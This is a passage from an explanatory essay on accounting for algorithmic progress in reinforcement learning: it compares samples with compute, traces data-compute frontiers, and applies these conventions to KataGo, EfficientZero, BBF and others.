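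Costs that don't depend on the number of steps don't affect the comparison if both algorithms incur them. One example is the cost of building the environment, which can be large. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. The cost of building an environment matters to the comparison only when one of the methods doesn't need it.

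A price also can't represent a hard limit on samples. If a laboratory's robot is available for only a week, the laboratory can't buy more time on it. Fu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of finding the least compute that reaches a score within a given data budget. Rybkin and colleagues suggest elapsed time or money as the common unit for data and compute. Amounts of money can always be added, but elapsed times can be added only if data collection and training happen one after the other. In Braun's chess system, they overlapped.

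### Three ways to report a gain

The simplest convention is to give one compute total, which includes the simulator, the searches and the updates, and to compare totals at a fixed score. This is effective compute as Epoch AI defines it. It can't count a saving twice, because every operation appears in the total once, and it makes gains in games comparable with gains in image recognition or language modelling. But it leaves out robot time and wages, and it requires a way to convert between work done on the processors that run a simulator and work done on the GPUs that run a network. It also doesn't show the number of samples, which a reader would need to judge how well the method would suit a slower environment.

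A *frontier* shows more. It is a curve of all the combinations of samples and compute with which an algorithm can reach a given score. Rybkin and colleagues trace it by varying σ, the number of updates per sample (a different σ from the one in the image model), and fit the number of samples with

D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min is a lower limit, however much extra training is done. In a hypothetical example, D_min is 100,000, β is 300,000, α is 1, and every update takes the same compute.

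| Updates per sample | Samples needed | Total updates | Extra updates for each sample saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 400,000 | |
| 2 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 175,000 | 700,000 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 137,500 | 1,100,000 | 10.7 |

The last column shows how much compute, measured in updates, generating a sample must take for neighbouring rows to use the same total compute. This break-even value rises fourfold with each doubling of updates per sample, so each further reduction in samples is worthwhile only in an environment that takes more compute to simulate. If generating a sample takes as much compute as 5 updates, the developer should stop at 4 updates per sample.

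A frontier lets us distinguish improvements to the algorithm from extra training. Suppose someone improves this algorithm so that D_min falls to 50,000, and reports a result at 4 updates per sample. The new version needs 125,000 samples, 3.2 times fewer than the 400,000 the old version needs at its usual setting of 1. The old version would need only 175,000 samples at 4 updates each, so extra training accounts for a factor of 2.3 and the improved algorithm for a factor of 1.4. Kielak showed the same confusion in Atari results by retuning Rainbow.

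The size of the improvement also depends on which quantity is held fixed. The old version reached the score with 175,000 samples and 700,000 updates. The new version could reach it with the same samples and 1.7 times fewer updates, or with the same updates and half the samples. Both factors measure the same improvement, so multiplying them would count it twice. With fewer than 100,000 samples, the old version can't reach the score with any amount of training, so there is no compute factor to calculate.

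Comparing algorithms by their data-compute frontiers requires many training runs. For their main robot-simulation benchmark, Rybkin and colleagues trained with several batch sizes, learning rates and update ratios, then added runs at two more update ratios with ten repetitions each. Few papers report anything similar, and published results often provide only one point for each of the two systems being compared. Two frontiers can also cross, in which case neither algorithm is better overall.

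The remaining convention is to give a separate gain for each of several sample prices, as in the table of simulators and robots. Someone choosing a method for a particular environment needs the gain at that environment's sample price. Separate gains also show that a method can be 84 times better for a robot and six times worse for a fast simulator. But prices change with wages and hardware, so old figures go out of date, and an author can pick the price that makes a method look good.

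Total compute is the best default measure of algorithmic progress in self-play and fast simulators. Readers also need the number of samples to see where the saving came from, but it isn't a second gain to multiply by the first. When samples require robot time or people's work, total compute is too narrow, and figures at stated prices are more useful. In either setting, a measured frontier is the best evidence when one is available.

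### The conventions applied

| Comparison | Reduction in samples | Gain by one compute total | Position on a frontier | Gain as the sample price rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo and ELF OpenGo | 10 to 14 | About 50 | Fewer samples and less compute | Falls from about 50 towards 2.5 to 3.5 |
| MuZero Reanalyse and MuZero (2019) | 100, at a much lower score | Unknown | Points for two different scores | Unknown |
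| EfficientZero and DQN | 500 | Probably 0.5 or less | Fewer samples, more compute | Rises from 0.5 or less towards 500 |
| BBF and DQN | 500 | Probably about 1 or less | Fewer samples, similar or more compute | Rises from about 1 or less towards 500 |
| BBF and EfficientZero | 1 | 4 to 7 | Same samples, less compute | Falls from 4 to 7 towards 1 |

KataGo is the only system in the table that clearly improved on its predecessor in both samples and compute. Its gain would be smaller in an environment where each move is slow or expensive to simulate. KataGo records only about a quarter of the positions it plays, but the unrecorded moves would have to be simulated too. When all moves are counted, KataGo played only 2.5 to 3.5 times fewer positions than ELF, a smaller reduction than the recorded samples suggest. Its method of mixing fast and full searches suits a game in which simulating a move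 takes almost no compute.

No convention gives a factor for Reanalyse's gain, because the 2019 versions reached different scores from each other, as did the 2021 runs. Calculating a factor would require knowing how much compute ordinary MuZero had used when its median score first passed 731%, the score that Schrittwieser and colleagues report for the 2019 version with fewer frames.

EfficientZero's row shows the largest disagreement between conventions. By the rough count above, it used at least 1.65 billion more evaluations than DQN and saved 49.9 million steps, so it comes out ahead only if saving a step is worth at least 33 extra evaluations. Measured in arithmetic, a step in an Atari emulator is worth far less than that, since it takes a few million processor operations, while 33 evaluations take more than 300 million multiplications. A step on a robot would be worth far more than 33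 evaluations.

### What the choice does to the shares of progress

Analysts often divide progress between algorithms and compute by comparing the logarithms of the two factors. Suppose developers used 100 times more compute, and better algorithms reduced the number of self-play games needed by a factor of 10 without changing the compute per game. Effective compute grew 1,000-fold, and algorithms account for one of the three factors of ten, or 33%. Counting the reduction twice, once as fewer games and once as less compute, would raise their share to 50%. Suppose instead that the new algorithm were like EfficientZero and needed 500 times fewer samples but twice the total compute. Treating the 500 as a compute gain would attribute 57% of the progress to algorithms, although their contribution measured by total compute would be negative.

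Epoch AI attributes about 45% of progress in image recognition to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets. In self-play, the data comes from games, and playing more of them takes more compute, so giving data a separate share would understate the contribution of compute.

Another difficulty is that some algorithmic innovations improve efficiency more at large amounts of compute than at small ones. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in language-model pretraining to innovations of this kind. In one of the paper's comparisons, as Epoch AI describes it, the transformer used in current language models was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

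A developer who moves from an LSTM at the smaller scale to a transformer at the larger one raises compute 30-fold and effective compute 780-fold. The switch to a transformer contributes a factor of 6.3, or 28% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, if it comes before the increase in compute, and a factor of 26, or 49%, if it comes after. Averaging the two orders gives 38%, but the average is only a convention for dividing a gain that needed both changes. KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero also varied with playing strength, so the same problem arises in self-play.

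All these shares leave out the compute that developers use to find the algorithm. Wu's ten ablation runs lasted about two days each, so together they took about as long as KataGo's 19-day main run, and there were also earlier trials. Braun's $43.20 also excludes the experiments behind the final design. That search compute is harder to avoid with large models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that some innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Developers can discover these failures only by using more compute.

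Adding this research compute to every run that uses the result would be wrong, because later users don't have to repeat the experiments. Whether the research saved more compute than it used is a separate calculation. A single KataGo run used about 72 fewer GPU-years than ELF, which would offset a great deal of experimentation. The cost of later improvements can be much harder to recover. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If a 1% improvement also cuts costs by 1%, it pays for itself only after people have spent $250,000 on training that benefits from it. That threshold would be higher if the estimate included the compute for experiments.

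Research compute matters for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. A tenfold algorithmic gain lets a developer reach the old score with a tenth of the compute, but researchers might not have found the algorithm without the compute they used to search for it. OpenAI observes that more efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments for the same time and money. A forecast that holds compute fixed and extends the past rate of algorithmic progress therefore probably overstates future gains, and none of these accounting conventions can measure by how much.
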